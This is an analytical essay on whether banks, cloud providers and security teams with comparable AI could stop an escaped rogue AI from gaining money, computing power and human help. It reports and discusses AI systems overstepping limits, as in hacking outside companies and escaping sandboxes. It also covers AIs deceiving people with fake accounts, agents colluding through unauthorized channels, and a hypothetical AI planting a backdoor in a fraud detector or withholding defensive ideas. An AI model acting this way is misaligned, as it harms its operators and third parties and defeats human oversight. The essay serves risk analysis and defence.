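# Can banks, cloud providers and security teams with comparable AI stop a rogue AI from gaining resources?

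## What a rogue AI would need, and who controls it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator and is no longer under their control. Researchers have written about this possibility for years, and it became ordinary news in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that models under test had hacked outside organizations. A copy of a model that escaped its developer would have no money, legal identity or computers of its own, and nearly everything it could use to get them belongs to someone else. Banks run the accounts, cloud providers own much of the computing power, software makers and security teams look after the machines, and online platforms carry the messages. These incumbents can use AI too, but people who study the problem disagree about whether AI of similar ability would let the incumbents keep a rogue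 system from gaining resources.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law objects to the word "rogue", arguing that only humans go rogue and that the label makes companies look helpless when they failed to specify what their software may do. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar point about the summer's incidents in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, saying that the agents did what their training rewarded, in badly secured test environments. Both objections concern motive and blame. The definition requires neither malice nor a secret plan, and a system pursuing an assigned goal on stolen computers needs the same computers as one pursuing its own goal. A strict reading of the definition does exclude the 2026 incidents, however, because whoever was running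 the models could still shut them down.

### The starting position

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with software that runs them on specialized processors called GPUs. It can act only while processors are running it, and whoever controls the processors can stop it. An escaped copy therefore needs a continuous supply of computing power before anything else. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, says in Gulf News that the critical step is when the system arranges to run on outside hardware and its developer can no longer unplug it, because the system pays for the service itself or because the people who pay do not know it is there.

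How much hardware that takes depends on the model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that today's most capable models need massive data centers just to run, and that very little infrastructure could host them. Serving millions of customers does take a data center, but running one copy takes far less. A server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a model with five terabytes of weights would fill about eight servers, or 64 processors. That is a lot for a new customer with no credit card to obtain, though it is a very small share of the cloud industry's capacity.

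The need for processors sets an AI apart from ordinary malicious software. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports a reply from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Lee said a traditional botnet costs its owner little to maintain, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, the vendor can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the attackers still have to pay for computing. Lee was talking about human attackers, but a model that had escaped with its own weights would be much like the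 open-weight user, free of the vendor's control but still in need of processors.

A rogue AI could buy the resources it needs or steal them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether software agents could sustain themselves, describes an agent that earns revenue in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls. The agent pays from the wallet for processing, storage and transaction fees, and keeps a reserve for bad periods. It can spend any surplus on more copies of itself, so that shutting down one copy would not stop the others. The agent relies on cryptocurrency because it is not a natural person and would struggle to use a bank. Its suppliers must also accept cryptocurrency, and some already do, including OpenRouter, a service that sells access to language models. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among common misconceptions,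 since the people who administer the servers can switch the agent off however much it has saved.

An Alibaba-affiliated research team found something close to the theft version. According to PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), a second-hand account of the team's findings, an agent on the training servers had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Its traffic was also consistent with cryptocurrency mining, which turns processor time into money. No prompt had asked for either. However, the agent was still on its owners' hardware, and their own security alerts led the researchers to it.

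Some tasks require a person, such as signing a lease, appearing in person at an identity check or carrying a server into a building. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AIs would recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and have them rent servers and property. The authorities could find this property very hard to detect because it would officially belong to a human. The AIs would then earn money there, buy more hardware and run more copies of themselves, which could earn more money and recruit more people. This process is usually called bootstrapping, which means turning a small foothold into money, computing power and human help, and using each to gain more of the others.

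Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each assumes that the AIs can use as much computing power as it took to train them. An escaped copy starts with very little. It has to gain resources and use them to run more copies many times over before there are enough copies to matter, and each time it has to deal with a business.

### The routes and their incumbents

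A rogue AI could gain resources by a financial, cyber or persuasion route, and different organizations control each. Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges control most of the financial route. They use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is before and during the relationship. They also use anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which include monitoring, reporting and freezing, to try to stop criminal money from moving.

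*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes extending these checks to software through a "Know Your Agent" scheme. A firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, what it can do, which accounts and spending limits it has, what evidence links its actions to an instruction, and who can pause it or revoke its authority. An escaped model could not truthfully name a responsible legal person or anyone able to revoke its authority, so it would have to lie, borrow a human's identity or keep to services that don't require this information.

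The cyber route includes breaking into machines and renting or stealing computing power. Software makers fix the flaws that intruders exploit, security teams watch the networks, and cloud providers decide who may rent processors. Cloud abuse detection means a provider's methods for finding and closing accounts used for fraud, hacking or unauthorized computing.

When a rogue AI tries to gain resources by persuading people, the incumbents are email services, social networks and code-sharing sites. They can delete fake accounts, but no firm controls what the person reading a message decides. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach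 us*. An Anthropic model had used fake accounts to win a human's approval. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* reports that the model at one point reasoned about waiting a few minutes before its next post to make it more believable. An AI may also be able to get people's help without deceiving them. *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an anonymous website, lists an AI agent that hired staff and managed a real café.

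The routes overlap. A stolen login gives a rogue AI computing power that it doesn't have to buy, and a hired helper can pass an identity check that a program would fail.

### Breaking in, breaking out and lasting escape

News reports use "escape" for different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting out of the environment meant to confine a model, usually a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system for tests). In a full escape, a copy of the model keeps running where its developer cannot reach it. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened, while full escape and insider infiltration, in Sourbut's words, "remain hypothetical but perhaps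 nearby".

A model can hack other companies without first escaping its test environment. Irregular, a security lab that ran tests for Anthropic and Meta, mistakenly gave the models access to the open internet. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reports that Anthropic's models then used weak passwords and unprotected entry points to get into the systems of three companies, two of which noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a sandbox that AISI publishes for other researchers but attacked nobody. OpenAI's models both left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By October, Anthropic's Claude had hacked four companies and Google's Gemini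 had hacked three others, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four groups by cause. Miner traces three of them to weak points in ordinary infrastructure, and the fourth is a controlled study. This makes what the models did look less remarkable, but it offers little reassurance about the cyber route, because weak passwords and careless configuration are common far outside AI test labs.

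A rogue AI would need more than a successful hack to make a lasting escape. Safety researchers speak of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, spreads across computing infrastructure and adapts to obstacles without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI systems at the time could not yet pass identity checks, set up copies that stay running, or get past realistic security. Thickstun said in 2026 that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* now lists some evidence of that kind, a University of Toronto demonstration in which an adaptive AI worm copied itself across a contained test network. It is still unclear whether a capable model's copies could survive outside the laboratory, where people would be looking for them.

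No public evidence shows that a rogue AI has gained these resources. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, some people suspected AI. Investigators pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found that no official or company had reported evidence of malicious AI.

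### What counts as closing a route

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. If it takes ten dollars of defense to offset one dollar of attack, the balance favors offense. AI Central's *Agents Attack* reports that the Israeli security firm Dream thought the balance had shifted toward offense after it studied a July 2026 operation in which AI agents hacked Taiwanese government systems. In Dream's view, the cost of a competent attack had collapsed while the cost of defense had not.

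Whether a route counts as closed depends on the standard. Under the strictest, exclusion, a rogue AI cannot get any foothold, not even one account, hacked server or helper. Under a looser standard, suppression, footholds will appear, but defenders must remove them faster than they multiply. Suppression fails in Thickstun's nightmare scenario, where people shut a model down in one place while it pops up in Russia, where they cannot get at it. Under the loosest standard, a cap, footholds persist but stay too small to matter.

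Suppose a cloud provider limits each new customer to one processor and closes most fraudulent accounts within days. A rogue AI with a supply of stolen card numbers opens accounts as fast as the provider closes them, so it always has about twenty. Exclusion has failed because the AI still gets accounts, and suppression has failed because the number never falls. The provider has still capped the AI at about twenty processors, which is enough to stop a model that needs 64 to run but not one that can run on twenty.

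Societies already live with human cybercrime under something like a cap. Sourbut puts the damage at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it "largely manageable". A rogue AI might not be manageable, because a more capable system can do more with a small foothold. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a blog post, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players, some of them former officials, responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers all over the world. That took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, since a superintelligence would probably find some way to expand from there. The exercise is mainly evidence of what its players believed, but if they were right, a cap would not work against such a system.

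The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the fugitive. Those who hope incumbents can close the routes assume the opposite, that incumbents have comparable AI. Comparable here means about as able as the rogue system at the task in question, and available to the defenders. A bank's AI, for example, would need to spot a false identity about as well as the rogue system can forge one. A stronger model that its developer has not released does not help a hospital's security team. The defending AI also needs enough freedom to act. The blog post gives the example of a side that insists on AIs that follow simple, predictable instructions, and so might lose to an opponent acting at superhuman speed.

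Finally, the defenders' AI has to be aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its legitimate operators intend. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky discusses the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop any one system from winning. He finds this reasonable against many AI horror stories, but it assumes that the AIs are on different sides. If they coordinate toward goals that humans don't share, each copy that a bank or cloud provider installs for protection adds to the number of AIs that could act against it.

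## The case that incumbents with comparable AI will hold

Paul Christiano made the balance-of-power argument more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI do what its developers want, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train modern chatbots. The essay concerns a world in which people hold most of the resources and an unaligned AI holds a few. Christiano argues that, given one assumption, the AI's share should stay about as small as it began.

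### The strategy-stealing assumption

"Stealing" here means copying. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many goals, as money and computing power are. Christiano includes this condition because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run and need to be able to decide later.

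Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. By assumption, each human group can do as well as the AI, so by symmetry all 100 players expect the same share of future influence. The shares add up to 100%, so the AI gets 1% on average and the humans get 99% between them. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's earlier work on coalitions in games with a fixed total to divide. The same reasoning applies to other starting shares, so humans who started with half of the resources would expect to keep half.

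The argument shows only that a strategy worth 99% exists, so the humans' best strategy is worth at least that much. They don't have to split up or imitate anyone, and they could do better by working together, for instance by finding unaligned AIs and shutting them down.

The assumption is most plausible for earning money, because an aligned AI can earn it in the same way as an unaligned one and pay it into a different bank account. If a rogue AI could support itself through freelance programming, thousands of companies with comparable AI could sell the same work and drive down the price. Theft is a harder case, since a bank with a capable AI won't rob other banks. But the assumption requires only an analogous strategy, not an identical one, and the bank could put the same effort into making robbery unprofitable. Whether that would work depends on the offense-defense balance.

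An escaped copy would start with much less than 1% of the world's computing power. If it needs 64 processors and the world has ten million like them, its share is 0.00064%, which would have to double between ten and eleven times to reach 1%. If the world's supply grew tenfold and the AI's share stayed the same, it would have 640 processors, enough for ten copies. The argument therefore implies a cap on the AI's share, but the AI can still grow in absolute terms, and some copies may survive indefinitely.

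### How the assumption can fail

Christiano doesn't claim to have proved the assumption, and much of the essay is a list of ways it could be false. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected in the comments that the name suggests a premise to draw conclusions from, when it is more like a goal to work toward. Christiano replied that it was something to assume for the purpose of an argument, but agreed that the goal of making it true could use a better name.

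Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most important of these. If people can build capable AI but can't align it, they can't use it to gain influence for themselves. For example, if every very capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, but it wouldn't work for anyone with other goals.

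Other failures come from human weaknesses that an AI doesn't share. People need food, clean air and working immune systems, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten to release a plague, though the AI would itself depend on fragile infrastructure. People can also be manipulated. An aligned AI takes direction from someone, so a rogue AI that changes what that person wants doesn't need to defeat the aligned AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would accept living that way.

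People also spend much of what they have on the present, while a rogue AI could reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai called that too glib, because even a one-time loss could be large. In the same exchange, Christiano added a failure the essay had left out, which is that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

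Dai's main objection was that a user with a safe AI may be unable to copy a rogue AI's strategy. A safe AI stays within what its user wants and understands, and the rogue AI's strategy may be too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano answered that the user doesn't need to understand it. The user could tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would work out the rest. This keeps the defenders competitive, but it depends heavily on alignment, because the user has to trust an AI whose plans are too complicated to check.

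### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and hoped it would be much lower in practice.

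Christiano has also given lower figures, all of them personal judgments. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites his September estimates of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. In mid-November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

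The warning is compatible with the 2019 argument, though it sounds like a retraction. The argument applies if humans have aligned AI and most of the resources, and the warning is that they may soon have neither. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at almost everything. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he puts the Alignment Research Center's own approach closer to a 10% chance of success than to 50%.

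Christiano's scenario also starts with AIs holding a far larger share of resources than one escaped copy trying to open a bank account would have. His main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research, so that AI improves AI faster than people can follow. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he describes a world four years from now with billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. If those systems were misaligned, humans might own 99% of the computers on paper while AIs that nobody could control ran on them.

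Christiano's model for how it might start is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over the systems evaluating them. A similar incident with a model several generations more capable could be hard to recover from. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, calls this a key point of disagreement and suspects that many people don't believe it. Mowshowitz also lists ways such an incident could end less badly. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

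Most of the warning therefore concerns whether defenders will have aligned AI at all, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they did. But one part applies even to well-equipped defenders. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that an AI could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether it was watching an AI attack or a government abusing its power. A bank's fraud detection would not help much against these tactics.

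### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In its pessimistic ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Such slow progress in defense is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

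Buterin assumes only that the defenders' AI isn't far behind the attacker's. Kokotajlo and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are much less hopeful about the defenders' chances in such a contest.

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favor defense strongly. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find plenty of bugs, and people disagree about how much harm an AI could do with even a six-month lead. But once such tools are openly available, a software maker can run them on every new version and fix the bugs they find before release. Formal verification, mathematically proving that code meets its specification, can rule out whole classes of error. Sandboxing reduces the amount of code that anyone has to trust.

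Some bugs would survive even then. Human intentions are complicated, so code can meet its specification and still not do what anyone wanted. Companies will also keep writing sloppy code where security isn't critical. Buterin argues that neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive, such as a building's air supply. But sloppy code in unimportant places might be all a rogue AI needed to get its first few computers. Buterin acknowledges being more optimistic than most experts. The essay's direct evidence is also thin. It consists of a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which was compiled by an AI research tool and assumes that programmers use the best security techniques.

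Buterin proposes countering superhuman persuasion by giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and checks incoming messages for manipulation. The super-persuader would then face a human helped by an analyzer only slightly less capable than itself. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does a simple version of this by scanning for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such tools in time, but thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some programmers. That might protect a government's decisions, but it would do less against a rogue AI that needs one gullible person to rent it a server, because the AI could target anyone without such a tool.

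Buterin comes close to arguing that strong defenses can make up for weak ones, most clearly in his section on disease, where he multiplies the effects of several partial measures. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a total reduction of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would be roughly enough to stop measles from spreading, although the immune boost on its own would hardly slow it. The same reasoning could apply to a rogue AI that has to pass an identity check, avoid fraud detection and keep a server running, provided it needs all three and succeeding at one doesn't make the others easier.

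Buterin also argues that defenders don't have to win outright. A high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Deterrence would probably work less well on an escaped copy that expects deletion anyway, because it has less to lose.

Strength in one area can't make up for every weakness in another. Buterin's physical defenses work only if the leading AI doesn't control the local authorities that run them, can't hack them all at once, and hasn't convinced the public that defending itself is unnecessary. If cybersecurity failed completely, the other defenses could fail too. Buterin therefore wants defensive technology spread widely among people and local authorities, and worries more about a single dominant AI than about open-weight models. Buterin still thinks slowing the development of superintelligence would help, because it would give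 everyone else longer to prepare.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone will have superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations adopt technology much more slowly than researchers invent it. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to involve supervising AI.

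Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be brilliant at finance and still have no account to trade from. Organizations usually test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so capability doesn't automatically turn into power. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on keeping capability from turning into power. They also treat AI as a tool for defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Software companies had adopted automated bug-finding long before language models existed.

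A rogue AI would try to take power without waiting for anyone to grant it, and the events of 2026 challenge the essay's argument on this point. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a follow-up essay on the pair's website, AI as Normal Technology, concedes several mistakes. The pair had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to the dangers of testing models before release, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity, and they call for urgent action even though the outcome is uncertain.

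According to the essay, the rest of the framework has held up. The agents' misbehavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gave society time to react. The essay also argues that known methods of control, meaning safeguards outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It adds that most cybercriminals use surprisingly little technology because their main difficulty is turning a break-in into money. If that is also true of a rogue AI, a rise in hacking ability would bring a smaller rise in resources. However, an AI could use stolen processors directly, so it could avoid this difficulty in a way that most human thieves can't.

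Defenders may not do any of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors resilience, which means spreading defenses across society, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because nonproliferation fails if its single chokepoint fails. But it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

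### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that if someone with bad intentions can build a dangerous AI, then larger, richer and better-organized groups can build AI that specializes in stopping it. He has compared this to a police force. The comparison fits in that police don't prevent every crime but mostly succeed because they outnumber and outspend any one criminal. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award, disagrees with this optimism. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that in 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%.

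The AIs defending against rogue systems would have to stay on humans' side. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, expects rogue AI to appear, but also many aligned AIs. He suggests the aligned AIs could use mathematical proofs to show each other that they are trustworthy and form a defensive coalition. He thinks they would find this easier than rogue systems would, because aligned AIs would have much in common, while each rogue system would have gone wrong differently. This directly addresses Karnofsky's worry that the AIs might coordinate against humans. But copies of one misaligned model would presumably share the same goals, so rogue systems might not be as divided as davidad hopes. The software tools for the plan were also still in development, with usable versions due by the end of 2027.

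Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, relies more on people's ability to respond. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he says that humanity would "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects security failures to do damage without ending the world, and expects each one to give people a chance to learn and fight back. He says that if OpenAI lost control of a system, another company might notice and the government could bomb the data center. Shapira replies that nobody seems to be in charge of the stop button, and that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over. Bombing is also most useful when the AI is in one known place, so it would probably work less well against copies scattered across rented servers.

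### What incumbents start with

LeCun's argument depends on the defenders having more of everything, and in most respects they do. A large bank or cloud provider already has money to buy security software, hire staff and pay for the best available models, while a newly escaped AI has to earn or steal its first dollar. Incumbents can also legally sign contracts, open accounts and rent processors under their own names. A rogue AI has to lie to do the same, and each lie gives somebody a chance to catch it.

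Defenders know their own systems. A software maker has the source code, and a security team can read the logs, learn what normal activity looks like and plant decoys that no honest user would touch. An intruder has to discover all of this while trying not to attract attention. This advantage helps little if a company doesn't look, as happened at two of the three companies that Anthropic's models broke into in the Irregular tests.

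Incumbents can work with the police and courts, which gives them powers that AI alone can't provide. Banks can report suspicious payments, courts can order a provider to hand over records, and officers can seize a server or question the person who rented it. A rogue AI can't get police help to avoid being shut down. Legal powers are weaker across borders, though, and investigators have to know that a crime has happened before they can use them.

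Computing power may be the incumbents' largest advantage. A rogue AI with 64 processors, enough to run one copy of itself, would have to use that copy to earn money, write malware and answer its human helpers. A provider that set aside 64,000 processors for security could run a thousand copies of an equally large model. The incumbents' models would also keep improving, while the rogue AI would keep its old weights unless it could steal new ones or gather enough computing power to train itself further. But defenders have far more to protect. If the provider had 10,000 business customers, each of its thousand copies would have to cover ten of them, while the rogue AI could concentrate on whichever customer was easiest to rob.

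## The case that comparable AI will not be enough

Money, computers and legal powers help incumbents only if they build working defenses in time and the AI running those defenses is on their side. Most people who expect incumbents to fail doubt that one of these conditions will be met. Several of them explained why in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which reposts Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong.

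### Defenses that nobody built in time

In his comment, Yudkowsky repeated a question he had put to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI: where was the AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why had nobody built it beforehand? "AI-induced psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that take hold during long conversations with a chatbot, often one that agrees with whatever the user says. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to a shutdown of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, let alone to massive investment in fast defenses.

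It is a good example because the companies whose chatbots fed the delusions also owned some of the most capable AI in the world, so a better model wasn't what was missing. On the scale of the problem, Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, though some of them would have been ill anyway.

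The companies did respond after the harm appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* (2026) tested a range of models by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm. Among OpenAI's models, the share of replies showing delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 64.1%. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower. But long conversations remained a weakness. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in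 users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A chatbot that only feeds fewer delusions falls short of the AI Yudkowsky asked for, which would talk people out of them. In early 2026, VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI* described one of the more promising remedies as a support group run largely by people who had been through such delusions.

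The best reply is that banks have more reason to hurry than chatbot companies do. A bank loses money when a criminal opens an account, while a chatbot company may profit from compulsive use. This reply is weaker for cloud providers, because they profit from a rogue AI that pays for its processors with honestly earned money. The harm from a late defense also depends on how quickly the AI can copy itself elsewhere. If a provider can find and close the AI's accounts a month after they open, the delay gives the AI a month of computing. But if the AI needs only a few days to copy itself somewhere safer, closing the accounts that late is useless.

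### When the best AIs are all misaligned

Kokotajlo's main objection is that defenders may have no trustworthy AI to build defenses with. In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has solved alignment. Its AIs then absorb, partner with or crush its competitors. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, but no such rival exists in the scenario. The misaligned AIs produce many wonderful technologies but sabotage any that would get in their way.

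Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same point about Buterin's whole list of defenses. He argues that AIs would develop all of them, and that the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If a defense would stop a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

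A bank could face a small version of this problem if it asked a misaligned AI to write its fraud detector. The AI might write one that catches almost every human criminal but ignores accounts whose applications contain a particular unusual combination of details. The bank's losses would fall and its managers would be pleased, but any copy of the AI that knew the combination could open an account.

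Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover risks, replied that people could notice the missing work. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it to stop. That training might also remove the AI's misalignment altogether, so withholding ideas would be risky for the AI. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the test would help. The test also can't show that the AI left out a project if no human expert would think of it.

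Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list reforms it hasn't made, yet there is no consensus that these omissions prove bad intent. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenAI would probably change if the US government and most of civil society pressed it to, and that a company has that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if a company's whole staff distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried.

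The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the people in charge are suspicious. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to evaluate alignment than whether they could build an aligned AI themselves. The misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test of alignment, perhaps for a long time.

A bank can test a fraud detector more directly than OpenBrain can test a list of ideas, by hiring people to attack it with forged documents. These attacks would show whether the detector often misses forgeries, but probably wouldn't reveal a secret combination of details that gets a forgery past it. A second detector from another developer would help catch forgeries with that combination, unless Demski is right that the two developers' AIs would be much alike.

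Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind an aligned AI could be. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they hadn't, or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to take longer than that. Davidson thinks six months is fine because a takeover and the physical infrastructure it requires would take years. His argument applies less well to the routes an escaped copy would use first than to robot factories. Opening accounts, guessing passwords and renting processors require no construction, and an AI could do a great deal of all three in six months.

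### Whether misaligned AIs would work together

If several companies each build a misaligned AI, Finnveden thinks the AIs would be more likely to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils than to keep each other in check. The government might buy military AI from different companies so that no single system controlled every unit, but this wouldn't help if all the systems were misaligned and could reach an agreement.

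The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that AIs can cooperate on a large scale. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorized way to communicate. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances to help the group. However, these agents came from one company and shared the goal of passing the same tests, so the incidents are weaker evidence about AIs with different goals.

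AIs with different goals would have to bargain with each other, and humans could bargain too. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that one AI might help humanity defeat two others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of splitting them three ways with the other AIs. If the AI was certain that a joint takeover would succeed, it could expect a third of everything. The human offer would be better if the AI saw more than about a 42% chance that humans would win and keep their word, because 0.42 × 80% is about 33%. If the takeover had only an even chance of success, the AI's expected share would fall to a sixth, and that threshold would fall to about 21%.

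Davidson added that a single defector could expose all the other AIs. The payment might not have to be enormous either, because some AIs might value each extra unit of resources much less than the last and so might settle for a small share.

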